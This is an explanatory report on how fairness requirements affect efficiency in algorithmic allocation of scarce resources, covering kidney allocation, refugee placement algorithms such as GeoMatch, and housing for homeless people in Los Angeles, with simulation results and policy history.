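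Blood type raises a different problem, because patients with type O can normally take kidneys only from type O donors, while type O kidneys can go to patients of any blood type. *Equity-efficiency trade-offs associated with alternative approaches to deceased donor kidney allocation* (Li, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation based on UK data in which 57% of waiting patients but only 46.5% of donors had type O. Even if every type O kidney went to a type O patient, these patients would get less than their share. A ranking that used blood type only to check compatibility could make the shortfall worse by giving type O kidneys to patients with other blood types who had slightly more to gain. In the US, OPTN reports lower transplant rates for patients with types O and B than for those with A and AB.

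Race affects allocation partly through waiting time. For decades, race-based equations overestimated the kidney function of Black patients, which delayed the start of their waiting time. A 2023 policy restored that time. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplants for these candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, though the rate has since begun to fall. Restoring waiting time could help only because it counts towards priority, which it would not under a ranking by life years alone. OPTN has also removed race and hepatitis C from the index it uses to grade donors' kidneys, and its committee planned a December 2025 review of OPTN data from the first six months after that change.

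### Five schemes in a UK simulation

Li and colleagues measured the effect on older patients directly. They simulated the allocation of 4,400 kidneys from 2,200 donors to a waiting list of 5,500 adults, adding a new patient each time someone received a transplant. Their main metric was the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less.

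They compared five schemes, all with the same minimum requirements for blood group and tissue match. One gave kidneys to compatible patients at random, and another to whoever had waited longest. The third was the UK's 2006 national scheme, a points system based on waiting time, tissue match, age and distance, among other things. Longevity matching offered the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival after a transplant, and otherwise followed the 2006 scheme. QALY maximisation gave each kidney to the patient who would gain the most QALYs compared with staying on dialysis.

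| Scheme | Recipients aged 60 or over | QALYs, recipients | QALYs, patients without a transplant | QALYs, everyone | Cost, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31% | 40,236 | 26,328 | 66,563 | £1,679m |
| Waiting time | 33% | 39,496 | 26,572 | 66,068 | £1,684m |
| UK 2006 scheme | 18% | 44,040 | 26,529 | 70,569 | £1,722m |
| Longevity matching | 18% | 44,704 | 20,961 | 65,665 | £1,473m |
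| QALY maximisation | 4% | 48,045 | 20,504 | 68,549 | £1,499m |

Total QALYs among recipients were highest under QALY maximisation. They were 8.3% lower under the 2006 scheme, 16.3% lower under random allocation and 17.8% lower under allocation by waiting time. These differences are not exactly the loss that fairness requires, because the researchers did not optimise any of the three fairer schemes. As with the US proposal, better weights might recover some of the loss.

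The higher total came with a very different group of recipients. People aged 60 or over made up 29% of the initial waiting list and 31% of recipients under random allocation, but only 4% under QALY maximisation. The share aged 18 to 39 rose from 19% to 42%. Women's share rose from 42% to 50%, and the share with diabetes fell from 15% to 11%. Li and colleagues did not report recipients by ethnicity or blood group.

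Longevity matching gave people over 60 the same share of kidneys as the 2006 scheme, and its recipients had 1.5% more QALYs in total. That would be a small move towards the frontier, but the improvement may be due to chance, since the averages per recipient, 17.2 and 17.1 QALYs, were well within each other's margins of error.

The ranking changes when the total includes patients who did not get a transplant. The fairer 2006 scheme then comes first, and would produce 2,020 more QALYs than QALY maximisation. It would also cost £224 million more, or £110,741 for each extra QALY.

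However, that reversal is weak evidence. Patients' total QALYs are what they would have had on dialysis plus whatever transplants add, and QALY maximisation gives each kidney to the person predicted to gain the most. Choosing one kidney at a time can miss the best overall plan, but the better result from a scheme with other aims suggests that the predictions or the accounting also contributed.

The figures for longevity matching support the same conclusion. Its recipients were almost identical to those of the 2006 scheme in age, sex and diabetes, so the people left waiting should have been similar too. Yet the people left waiting lived another 6.8 years on average, compared with 9.0 under the 2006 scheme.

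The totals for everyone also depend on the assumption that nobody still waiting at the end of the simulation ever gets a transplant. Li and colleagues say this is unlikely to hold, that its net effect is hard to predict, and that future work should test alternatives. The totals for recipients don't depend on this assumption, but they include years that recipients would have lived on dialysis anyway.

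### US policy since the proposal

The US did not adopt the proposal that Bertsimas and colleagues had improved on. In 2014 it introduced a form of longevity matching, with the same 20% cut-offs as in the UK simulation. Under this rule, a minority of kidneys are allocated to gain extra life years, and the rest are allocated by other criteria. The rule was still in force in July 2025.

The country has also replaced fixed geographic regions with sharing by distance from the donor. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models what happens when regions merge their waiting lists. A larger pool wastes fewer organs, because a kidney with no suitable patient in one region may suit someone in another. This shifts the frontier outwards, so every region can gain.

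But maximising the total across all patients often leaves some regions worse off than before, because it takes too many organs from regions with a high supply. Okada proposes maximising the total subject to the constraint that no region loses by joining. As in the 2013 method, the fairness constraint is met by changing the ranking, here by adjusting the priorities of different classes of patients.

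In 2018 OPTN began a larger overhaul, called continuous distribution, to replace rigid categories with a single points score for every organ. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* explains that under the older rules, a candidate in a zone closer to the donor hospital could stay ahead of one further away, no matter how much sicker the more distant candidate became. With a single score, a large enough difference in urgency can outweigh distance.

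Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2024), in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe a tool that they built with OPTN to choose the weights. It combines machine learning, simulation and optimisation to show committee members how a gain on one objective affects the others. With the 2013 method, a committee has to set fairness constraints at the start, whereas with this tool it can first see how much each constraint would worsen other outcomes. OPTN's lung committee used the tool, and its official proposal included weights that the analysis had identified as critical points in the trade-offs. The resulting policy has governed all deceased-donor lungs in the US since March 9, 2023. Simulations projected that it would cut waiting-list deaths by about 20% relative to the previous policy, so the old rules, like the kidney proposal, seem to have left a lot of room for improvement.

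*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same collaboration then turned to kidneys. The kidney committee considered extending longevity matching beyond the top 20%, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explored several ways to do it. The committee decided against it. Members doubted that the scores for kidneys and candidates were accurate enough across the whole range, and worried about access for candidates in the middle.

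The kidney policy has not taken effect. In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, paused all new work on continuous distribution until OPTN had dealt with organs allocated out of sequence. An organ is allocated out of sequence when a procurement organisation departs from the ranked list, often to place a kidney before it becomes unusable. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that this happened to 4,595 kidneys in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. The median position at which organisations left the list also moved from the 393rd to the 28th. Neither the total nor the fairness predicted for a formula will hold if many kidneys bypass its ranking.

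In April 2026, OPTN board members heard that out-of-sequence allocation had fallen since 2025, and that a working group had drawn up criteria for a separate, faster route for hard-to-place kidneys. Several parts of that work were still unfinished or paused. Lungs are still allocated under continuous distribution, but the board had approved an emergency change to the policy by February 2026. OPTN opened the change to public comment from May 20 to July 3.

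## Placing refugees in towns: a small cost and how it arises

Refugee placement, unlike kidney allocation, gives everyone a place. Governments and resettlement agencies choose the town or region where a newly arrived family will live, and this affects whether the adults find work. In simulations on US and Dutch data, protecting each group's chances of employment usually lowered total employment by 1% or less.

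Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, ran these simulations. In their model, $T$ families arrive one at a time. A statistical model trained on earlier refugees predicts the chance $w_{tj}$ that family $t$ will find employment in place $j$, which has room for $s_j$ families. Let $z_{tj}$ be 1 if family $t$ goes to place $j$ and 0 if not. The task is to

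$$\text{maximise } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,j} w_{tj}\, z_{tj} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t z_{tj} \le s_j \ \text{ for each place } j,$$

with every family in exactly one place. The agency has to place each family before it knows who will come next, and it cannot change its mind later. If it simply sent each family to the place with the best prospects, the strongest job markets would fill up early, and a later family with much more to gain from one of them would find it full.

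### Two towns

Freund and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two towns that have room for 50 refugees each. Each of the 50 people in group A has a 0.9 chance of finding work in the first town and a 0.7 chance in the second. For each of the 50 people in group B, the chance is 0.2 in the first town and 0.1 in the second. Everyone is more likely to find work in the first town, but being placed there raises the chance by 0.2 for someone in A and only 0.1 for someone in B.

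The unconstrained strategy therefore places everyone in A in the first town, which is the better one, and everyone in B in the other. This produces 45 expected jobs for A and 5 for B. Giving the first town to B instead produces 35 jobs for A and 10 for B. B's employment rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the total falls from 50 jobs to 45, so the price of fairness is 10%.

Even then, 70% of A have work. No placement can achieve outcome parity, because B's rate cannot rise above 20% and A's cannot fall below 70%. Any fairness requirement therefore has to be weaker than equal employment.

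### Three ways to set a floor

Freund and colleagues let a policymaker set a floor for each group's average chance of employment, whereas the floors in the kidney method applied to the number of organs. They study three rules for setting the employment floors.

The random-assignment rule sets each group's floor at the average it would reach if places were drawn by lot. Many countries already assign refugees almost at random, so this rule ensures that an algorithm leaves no group worse off than before. In the two-town example, the floors are 80% for A and 15% for B.

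The proportionally optimised rule gives each group the same share of places in every town as its share of arrivals, and places the group's members as well as possible within that share. In the two-town example, the floors are again 80% and 15%, because everyone in a group has the same prospects. The rules differ when members of a group suit different towns. Suppose half of a group would have a 60% chance of work in the first town and 20% in the second, and the other half the reverse. With half of its places in each town, the group would average 40% under random assignment and 60% if everyone went to the town where they had the better chance.

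The max-min rule sets the same minimum employment rate for every group, at the highest level that all of them can reach at once. In the example this is 20%, the most that B can achieve. The rule is based on raw employment rates, so it favours whichever group has the worst prospects.

The floors under either of the first two rules require splitting both towns evenly, which leaves 47.5 expected jobs, a loss of 5%. The max-min rule gives the whole first town to B and loses the full 10%.

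### A price for each place and a weight for each group

Before anyone arrives, the researchers' first algorithm, amplified bid price control, uses past data to simulate many possible years of arrivals. It then calculates two sets of numbers from these simulations. The price $\mu_j$ is the expected later loss to the total if a family takes a slot in place $j$ now. The amplifier $\lambda_g$ is an extra weight for group $g$, which is zero if the group is likely to reach its floor without help. Both are shadow prices, like the bonuses in the kidney method.

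When a family from group $g$ arrives, the algorithm scores each place as

$$(1+\lambda_g)\,w_{tj} - \mu_j$$

and sends the family to the place with the highest score. If that place is full, the family goes to the place with the most room left.

In the two-town example with no fairness requirement, a price of 0.15 for the first town and zero for the second gives the best total. Members of A score 0.75 in the first town and 0.7 in the second, so they go to the first. Members of B score 0.05 and 0.1, so they go to the second. Under the max-min rule, B could have an amplifier of 2, which triples its members' chances in the formula, and the first town could have a price of 0.25. Members of B then score 0.35 in the first town and 0.3 in the second, while members of A score 0.65 and 0.7, so the two groups swap towns.

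Adding a fixed bonus, as in the kidney method, would have no effect here because a family would get the same bonus in every town, leaving the order of the towns unchanged. Multiplying a group's chances increases the differences between towns, so the group can get priority over others for places in the towns that most improve its chances.

Freund and colleagues prove that a group's possible shortfall from its floor shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's size. But the proven limits are very loose. For the largest group in their Dutch data, with 428 cases, the formula allows a shortfall of more than 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. The practical case for the algorithm therefore rests on the simulations.

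### A second algorithm for small groups

The amplifier makes a group reach its floor on average over many arrivals, so a small group may still miss it. With only three or four members, one unlucky placement can lower the group's average. A small group's members might also all arrive late in the year, when the places that suit them are full.

The second algorithm, conservative bid price control, tracks how far each group is ahead of or behind its floor. When a family arrives, the algorithm cautiously estimates how much the family's group could still gain if all its later members went to their best places. If the group should still be able to reach its floor, the algorithm places the family as the first algorithm would. Otherwise it sends the family wherever that family's chance of employment is highest, regardless of the price.

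The algorithm also reserves some slots for these priority placements and releases them when all the other slots are full. In the simulations, the researchers reserved one slot in each place. Priority placements lower the total because some of them take slots that would have done more for a later family.

### Results in the US and the Netherlands

Freund and colleagues used records from 2016. The US data covered 1,175 cases from one of the largest resettlement agencies, with 27 possible locations, and the outcome was employment within 90 days. They grouped these refugees by country of origin, which gave 26 groups of between 1 and 331 cases. The Dutch data covered 1,543 cases and 35 locations, and the outcome was employment within two years. They grouped these refugees either by age, into ten groups, or by education, into seven, and every group had at least 30 cases.

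The researchers drew 50 simulated years of arrivals from each dataset. The table shows predicted employment as a percentage of the best possible total, which requires knowing all the arrivals in advance and setting no floors.

| Groups and fairness rule | Floors, arrivals known | No floors, one at a time | Amplified algorithm | Conservative algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch age groups, max-min | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
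| Dutch age groups, proportional | 100 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Dutch age groups, random | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Dutch education groups, max-min | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Dutch education groups, proportional | 100 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Dutch education groups, random | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| US countries of origin, max-min | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| US countries of origin, proportional | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| US countries of origin, random | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

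With all arrivals known, the price of fairness is at most 1% in eight of the nine cases and 3% in the other. When families arrive one at a time, even an algorithm with no floors loses 1 to 2% because it must place each family without knowing who will arrive later. The amplified algorithm usually loses nothing more, to the nearest percentage point, and at worst another two points. The conservative algorithm loses up to one point more than the amplified one. The paper's introduction puts each of these additional losses at about 0 to 1%. The range in its abstract, 1 to 5%, is higher because it also includes the loss from not knowing who will arrive.

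In exchange, the worst-off groups did much better. The researchers divided each group's average chance of employment by its floor and took the lowest ratio in each simulated year. Without floors, this ratio averaged less than 0.5 in several cases. It was at least 0.91 with the amplified algorithm in the Dutch data, and at least 0.92 with the conservative algorithm in the US data.

Placing people at random reached only 46% of the best total in the Dutch data and 67% in the US data, and it often left groups below the floors set by the other two rules.

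### Why the cost was lower than in the two towns

The algorithm would have met some floors anyway, so imposing them did not reduce aggregate performance. This was common under the random-assignment rule, because an algorithm that matches people to suitable places usually does better than random assignment for most groups.

Where a floor was binding, the algorithm could often meet it with swaps that lowered total employment only slightly. Freund and colleagues give an example in which someone in one group has a 0.70 chance of work in the first town and 0.40 in the second, and someone in another group has chances of 0.68 and 0.39. Giving the first town to the second person raises that person's chance by 0.29 and lowers the total by only 0.01 jobs. As before, the loss is the difference between what the two people gain from being in the first town, here 0.30 and 0.29. In the original two-town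 example, raising the chances of someone in B by 0.1 also lowers the total by 0.1.

Real groups are also more mixed than those in the two-town example. In the Dutch data, people of similar age or education often suited different places, which gave the algorithm many more swaps to choose from.

The case with the largest overall loss, Dutch age groups under the max-min rule, looks more like the two towns. Older refugees were less likely to find work, and a good match helped them less than it helped younger refugees. Raising the oldest groups to the common floor meant giving them more than their share of the places that suited them, and younger refugees lost more from this than older ones gained.

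### Why small groups remain difficult

Half of the 26 nationalities in the US data had fewer than ten cases. Under the proportionally optimised rule, the smallest nationality fell below its floor every time with the algorithm that had no floors to meet, 91% of the time with the amplified algorithm, and never with the conservative algorithm.

This protection came partly at the expense of large groups. With the conservative algorithm, three of the four largest nationalities missed their floors in 74% to 82% of simulations, though by only about 2% on average. One of those three had done worse with no floors imposed, falling 18% short on average.

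No algorithm can remove the problem entirely, because a floor can depend on who arrives later. Under the max-min rule, a single refugee from a new group with no chance of work anywhere would lower the floor for every group to zero. Without that person, the floor could be much higher, but the agency finds out only after placing most of the year's arrivals. Freund and colleagues prove that under this rule no algorithm can reliably come close to both the floors and the best total.

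The problem is worse when arrivals change from year to year. The researchers ran the algorithms on the 2016 arrivals in their real order, using only 2015 data to set the prices and amplifiers. Some nationalities had no arrivals in 2015 and so had no amplifier, and the researchers assigned their members to the best place still available. With no floors, the algorithm reached 96% of the best total in the Dutch data and 92% in the US data. The conservative algorithm reached as little as 93% and 89%. Fairness therefore lowered the total by up to three percentage points, less than the four to eight points lost by not knowing who would arrive.

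The method also assumes that each person belongs to only one group, so it cannot protect overlapping groups at the same time, such as older refugees, refugees from a particular country, and older refugees from that country. And because a floor applies to a group's average, a group can meet it when a few members have excellent prospects and many have poor ones.

### Use and field results

As with the redesigned kidney system, these percentages come from the same predictions used to choose the placements. Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, shows that this can make large gains appear where none exist, because an optimiser tends to pick the options whose value the model has overestimated. One test uses a simulated refugee-matching problem in which no strategy can beat random placement. If the gains from matching are partly illusory, the estimated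 loss from fairness is also uncertain, because it comes from the same predictions.

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues tested the gains from matching in a field trial of 2,000 cases that Switzerland placed between 2020 and 2023 (*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, 2026). Half the cases received a recommendation from GeoMatch, a tool that predicts refugees' employment in each canton, and half received a random one. Placement officers followed about 97% of the recommendations and did not know which were random.

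Refugees in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months over the first three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33 points. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic, the gain was 3.9 points. These gains are far smaller than those in the Dutch simulations, where matching more than doubled employment compared with random placement. GeoMatch, the Swiss tool, operated under tighter limits, including no data on education or work experience.

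Both halves of the trial had to follow Swiss quotas that spread the main nationality groups across the cantons in the same proportions. This is close to the proportionally optimised rule, which gives each group its share of every canton and lets the algorithm find the best matches within those shares. Matching can therefore raise employment even under a strict form of allocation parity. The trial did not compare a fair strategy with an unconstrained one, so it does not measure how fairness constraints affect employment.

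Those quotas may still reduce refugee employment substantially. Bansak and colleagues cite earlier Swiss research in which refugees were more than twice as likely to work over the first five years if they were placed on the side of the French–German language border that matched their own language. An algorithm that must spread a nationality evenly across the country cannot make full use of this effect.

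In *Policies for Refugee Integration*, Hainmueller (2026) reviews 181 publications and finds that the available evidence on costs favours improving placement, though he co-led the Swiss trial. He says one major gap is the lack of evidence on whether findings carry over to other countries.

Several countries have tried GeoMatch. According to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* page, staff at a US resettlement agency have used GeoMatch's recommendations since 2023. A Dutch pilot began in 2021 and entered a trial phase in 2025. *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, a critical study based on documents released under freedom-of-information law, examines the Dutch system's unintended effects on refugees' rights and inclusion. Freund and colleagues designed their fairness algorithms as additions to GeoMatch, but nobody has yet published a field test of them.

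## Housing for homeless people: no measured cost

In two studies of housing for homeless people in the US, requiring fairness between racial groups had almost no effect on the predicted number of people who escape homelessness. Most people in these programmes get no housing, so the loss could have been large, as it was in kidney allocation. In the first study, one fairness requirement changed nothing, and another changed who got housing with very little reduction in the number predicted to escape homelessness. In the second, the fair strategy used information that was unavailable to the unconstrained strategy.

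### Sorting people by a vulnerability score

Los Angeles County offers homeless people two main kinds of housing. Permanent supportive housing combines an affordable home with continuing help, such as a case manager. Rapid rehousing is a short-term rent subsidy. Most people get neither and rely on services such as emergency shelters and street outreach.

For years, the county used a survey called the VI-SPDAT to decide who had priority. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 35 questions about a person's housing history, risks, daily life and health. The answers produce the vulnerability score of 0 to 17. Under guidance from OrgCode, the consultancy behind the survey, people who scored 8 or more had priority for supportive housing, those with 4 to 7 could get a rent subsidy, and those below 4 got only services. Staff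 known as matchers then chose someone for each vacancy, using the score, information from case workers and the unit's rules, such as accepting only veterans.

In *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) point out that these cut-offs don't account for how much each kind of housing helps people with a given score or how many homes become available. OrgCode itself called for new approaches in 2020. The score also favoured White people, who tended to score higher than everyone else.

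Officials also worried about what happened after people got housing. The 2018 committee report found more returns to homelessness among Black people. It also found that they made up 9% of the county's population but 40% of its homeless population.

The county's homeless services authority has since stopped ranking people by score and now uses the score only to help decide who is eligible. In July 2024, the authority also took over supportive housing matching from the county's eight service areas.

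### A price for each kind of housing

Tang and colleagues designed a strategy that compares what each person would gain from each kind of housing. When someone enters the system, statistical models use their survey answers and other records to predict the chance $m_t$ that they will stay out of homelessness with each kind of help $t$. The strategy then puts them in the queue for the help with the highest value of

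$$m_t - \mu_t.$$

The price $\mu_t$ is a shadow price, as in the refugee algorithm, and is zero for going without housing. Each home that opens up goes to the first person in its queue.

Suppose a person's score for each option is their chance of staying out of homelessness with that option, minus 0.08 for a rent subsidy or 0.20 for supportive housing. One person has a 0.50 chance without housing, 0.60 with a subsidy and 0.75 with supportive housing. Their scores are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, so they join the queue for supportive housing, which has the highest score. Another person has chances of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.78. Their scores are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58, so they join the queue for a subsidy.

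To meet a fairness requirement on how often a group gets one kind of housing, the strategy adds a bonus or penalty to the group's scores for that housing, like the kidney method's bonus for older patients. A bonus of 0.05 for supportive housing would raise the second person's score from 0.58 to 0.63 and move them into that queue. To raise a group's outcomes, the strategy multiplies the chances of the group's members, as the refugee algorithm does.

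### Results in Los Angeles

The researchers had records for 63,764 people whom the county assessed between January 2015 and December 2019. They designed the strategies using the records of people assessed through 2017, and tested them on those assessed in 2018 and 2019. There were enough rent subsidies for 14.2% of people and enough supportive housing for 8.7%, or about 23% in total.

The main metric was the share of people who did not return to homelessness within two years. The county does not track returns directly, so the researchers counted someone as having returned if they later enrolled with an emergency shelter, a street outreach programme or a similar service.

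The main fairness requirements were that Black people, Hispanic people and a combined group of everyone else who was not White do at least as well as White people, either in their chance of getting each kind of housing or in their outcomes. Two stricter versions aimed to keep all the groups within one percentage point of each other.

| Strategy | Share who avoid a return to homelessness |
|---|---|
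| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| Historical assignments | 59.46% |
| Cut-offs on the vulnerability score | 59.80% |
| Unconstrained | 62.53% |
| Minority groups get housing at least as often as White people | 62.51% |
| All groups get housing at similar rates | 62.50% |
| Minority groups have outcomes at least as good as White people's | 62.53% |
| All groups have similar outcomes | 62.52% |
| Perfect foresight | 63.45% |

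Perfect foresight is the same kind of strategy, but with the test period's arrivals and outcomes known in advance. The unconstrained strategy improved on the historical assignments by 3.07 points, which Tang and colleagues estimate would mean roughly 500 more people leaving homelessness each year. None of the fairness requirements reduced that gain by more than 0.03 points.

### A requirement that the unconstrained strategy already met

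The unconstrained strategy and the one with the one-sided outcome requirement both scored 62.53%. In the test data, every minority group already did at least as well as White people under the unconstrained strategy, and under the historical assignments too. The requirement was therefore not binding and would not be expected to lower the total, so the equal scores are not evidence that fairness reduces effectiveness only slightly.

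This result can be consistent with the committee's finding that Black people returned to homelessness more often. The committee looked at people who had received supportive housing, while Tang and colleagues average over everyone assessed, more than 90% of whom never received it. If 9% of each group lived in supportive housing, and Black residents returned to homelessness ten percentage points more often than White residents, this would add only 0.9 points to the gap between the groups' averages. A small difference in the other direction among everyone else could cancel that out. A fairness requirement that addressed the committee's concern would have to compare outcomes among residents of supportive housing, and it could have a quite different effect on overall effectiveness.

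The stricter outcome requirement did change decisions. The models predicted that people in the combined group would do better than others without housing, so the strategy gave them each kind of housing far less often to bring the groups' outcomes together. It was therefore withholding housing from the group for which the models' predictions were least accurate, and which made up only about 7% of the sample.

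### A requirement that changed who got housing

The allocation result is better evidence. The unconstrained strategy gave supportive housing and rent subsidies to Hispanic people and the combined group less often than to White people. It also gave supportive housing to Black people slightly less often than to White people. Requiring minority groups to get housing at least as often as White people removed these gaps, so the constraint was binding.

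It lowered the total by 0.02 points, a price of fairness of 0.03%. If the total counts only the people whom housing keeps from returning to homelessness, the price of fairness is 0.24%. The loss amounts to about three people a year and is less than 1% of the gain over the historical assignments.

Because the loss is so small, the people who lost places must have stood to gain only slightly more than the people who replaced them. If the requirement led one person in every 100 to lose a place, for example, the average difference in benefit was two percentage points. Tang and colleagues suggest that the small loss may be due to this particular application or to the flexibility of their method. The records contain more than 100 characteristics, so the strategy has many ways to select people in each group who would benefit about equally.

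Maximising the total did not mean passing over the most vulnerable people either. In Los Angeles, a person's risk without housing had a 93% correlation with their predicted gain from the most suitable type of housing. Older refugees, by contrast, had less to gain from a good match. Some of the Los Angeles correlation may be an artefact, because both figures depend on the predicted chance of a good outcome without housing. If a model underestimates that chance, the person will look both more vulnerable and more likely to benefit.

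Aiming for similar rates across groups, rather than setting a minimum for minority groups, did not help the people officials were most worried about. This strategy gave Black people less of both kinds of housing than any other strategy, including the historical assignments. It also did not produce the smallest gaps between groups in the test data.

The strategies may not all have come from the same policy class. The fair strategies use race. The method allows but does not require the unconstrained strategy to use it too, and it is unclear whether the Los Angeles version did. If it did not, an unconstrained strategy that used race might have scored more than 62.53%. It still could not have beaten perfect foresight, so according to these models the allocation requirement lowers the total by at most 0.94 points, or 1.5%.

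### Outcomes that nobody observed

These percentages are predictions. Nobody can observe how a person who got a rent subsidy would have done in supportive housing, or with no housing. Researchers have to estimate those outcomes to evaluate a strategy that assigns people differently than case managers did.

Tang and colleagues fitted models that predict each person's outcome under each kind of help. Case managers did not assign help at random, so comparing people who got different kinds would be misleading. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to people who received help that was unusual for someone like them. If only one in ten people with certain characteristics got a subsidy, each recipient counted ten times. The researchers then looked for models whose predictions matched the records, so that about 60% of people given a 60% chance of avoiding a return did avoid one.

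The researchers used one set of models to design the strategies and another to evaluate them. This improves on the kidney and refugee simulations, which used the same predictions for both. The two sets are not fully independent, because the first uses data from 2015 to 2017 and the second uses data from all the years.

Both sets also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the case managers' choices and people's outcomes. But an official interviewed by Johnston and colleagues said the county's database does not necessarily record which disability or chronic illness someone has, although a person with schizophrenia may need very different support from a person with a prosthetic leg. Case managers may know these details and act on them. If they tended to choose supportive housing for people with the most serious unrecorded problems, the models will underestimate how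 much it helps.

Models can also understate the loss of effectiveness from fairness requirements. Only about 5,600 people in the data received supportive housing, and when the researchers checked the models by race, predictions were less accurate for supportive housing than for rent subsidies. With so few cases, a model can easily miss differences in how much people benefit. If it predicts the same benefit for two people, moving a home from one to the other appears to make no difference. The allocation requirement changed who got supportive housing, so it could reduce effectiveness by more than the measured 0.02 points.

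The outcome measure also counts someone as a success if they end up back on the street but never enrol with an outreach programme. Another official told Johnston and colleagues that outreach programmes serve Hispanic people less often than their share of the homeless population would suggest. If so, the records miss some of their returns to homelessness. Hispanic people could then appear to do as well as White people when they do not, and an outcome requirement that seems to be met might be binding.

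The choice of models affects the estimated improvement far more than the fairness requirements do. An earlier version of Tang and colleagues' paper, on the same 63,764 people, put the improvement over the historical assignments at 1.9%. After changes that included a new way of choosing the outcome models, it rose to 5.16%. In both versions, the fairness requirements reduced the improvement very little, which supports a loss close to zero. But 0.02 points is tiny compared with the change between versions, so the evidence cannot establish the exact size of the loss or rule out a small gain.

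### Homeless youth: a fair strategy with extra information

In *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022) found that a fair strategy could do slightly better than an unconstrained one. They used records of 10,922 homeless young people in 16 US communities from 2015 to 2017, but had to exclude more than 4,700 whose outcomes were pending or unknown.

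Their method keeps a version of the vulnerability score but sets new cut-offs, based on how much housing helps people with different scores. It assigns each score group the kinds of help its members can get, and people wait their turn for them. The main metric is the rate of stable exit from homelessness. The fairness requirement sets a minimum rate for every demographic group, to help the worst-off group as much as possible. The researchers applied it separately to race (White, Black and other) and to age.

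They estimated each strategy's results in several ways. One, a doubly robust estimate, combines a model of outcomes with a model of who received which help, and is unbiased if either model is right. By this estimate, the exit rate was 0.76 for the strategy that was fair by race, 0.75 for the unconstrained strategy, and 0.73 for the communities' actual assignments. OrgCode's recommended cut-offs would have achieved only 0.63, below the 0.66 from letting everyone wait in a single line. These cut-offs reserve rent subsidies for people who score 4 to 7, but the subsidies helped people with scores above 7 the most.

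The fair strategy could outperform the unconstrained one because the two came from different policy classes. The unconstrained strategy sorted people by score alone, whereas the fair strategy also used race. Rahmattalabi and colleagues attribute the result to this extra flexibility.

Using race to allocate housing can both increase the number of people who leave homelessness and improve fairness. Suppose ten Black and ten White young people have the same score, and there are ten places. A place raises a Black person's chance of leaving homelessness by 0.3 and a White person's by 0.1. A strategy that uses only the score gives about five places to each group, for two extra exits. A strategy that also uses race can give all ten places to the Black group, for three extra exits. If Black youth were worse off to begin with, this also narrows the gap between the groups. But an unconstrained strategy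 with the same information would allocate the places the same way, so the extra exit comes from using race, not from the fairness requirement.

In the study, the racially fair strategy made the highest scorers of every race eligible for supportive housing, along with Black youth with middle scores. The worst-off racial group then had an exit rate of 0.76, the same as the overall rate, so the groups' outcomes must have been almost the same. The researchers had consulted a community advisory board that included housing providers and people who had been homeless. Its members suggested that a fair system should make special accommodations for historically disadvantaged people.

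The researchers also tested a version that had to offer the same kinds of help to everyone with the same score, whatever their race. The exit rate for the worst-off racial group fell to 0.73, still above the 0.69 under the actual assignments and the 0.61 under the recommended cut-offs. The same restriction on age lowered the rate for the worse-off age group from 0.74 to 0.69, compared with 0.64 under the actual assignments. Using race and age therefore raised exit rates for the groups that were doing worst. The study doesn't report the overall exit rate of the race-blind fair strategy, only the rate for its worst-off group. Without the overall rate to compare with the 0.75 of the race-blind unconstrained strategy, we can't tell whether fairness lowered the overall exit rate, or by how much.

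The difference of 0.01 between the two strategies is also too small to mean much. A second estimate gave 0.75 for the fair strategy and 0.74 for the unconstrained one, and a third gave 0.76 for both. The strategy that was fair by age scored the same as the unconstrained strategy on the doubly robust estimate.

### How policymakers responded

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who help set Los Angeles's rules for matching people to housing, two of whom had been homeless themselves. They showed the interviewees two strategies from the earlier version of Tang and colleagues' paper, one designed for allocation parity and the other for outcome parity. Each was projected to produce about 300 more exits from homelessness than the historical assignments. Eric Rice and Phebe Vayanos co-wrote the interview study as well as both housing studies, so the interviewers were not neutral outsiders.

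By the end of the interviews, five of the policymakers had a positive view of using AI for matching, seven had mixed views and one was opposed. Many hoped it would reduce human bias and save time for overworked staff. The one opposed thought it would sever a human connection.

The policymakers appreciated the gains in fairness but disagreed about which kind of parity to aim for. A single strategy can rarely achieve both kinds, and the two strategies were expected to achieve the same total, so the policymakers could not choose between them by comparing totals. One preferred allocation parity, fearing that a system built for outcome parity would learn from past allocations in which Latino and Asian people may have received few resources. Another objected to allocation parity because not everyone needs permanent supportive housing.

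Many of them distrusted the data. They described the county's records as "horrible", "messy" and often inaccurate, and said some survey scores were too high because people knew a higher score could lead to housing. One said staff often record that they have housed someone without checking later whether the placement worked, yet the models have to predict later outcomes.

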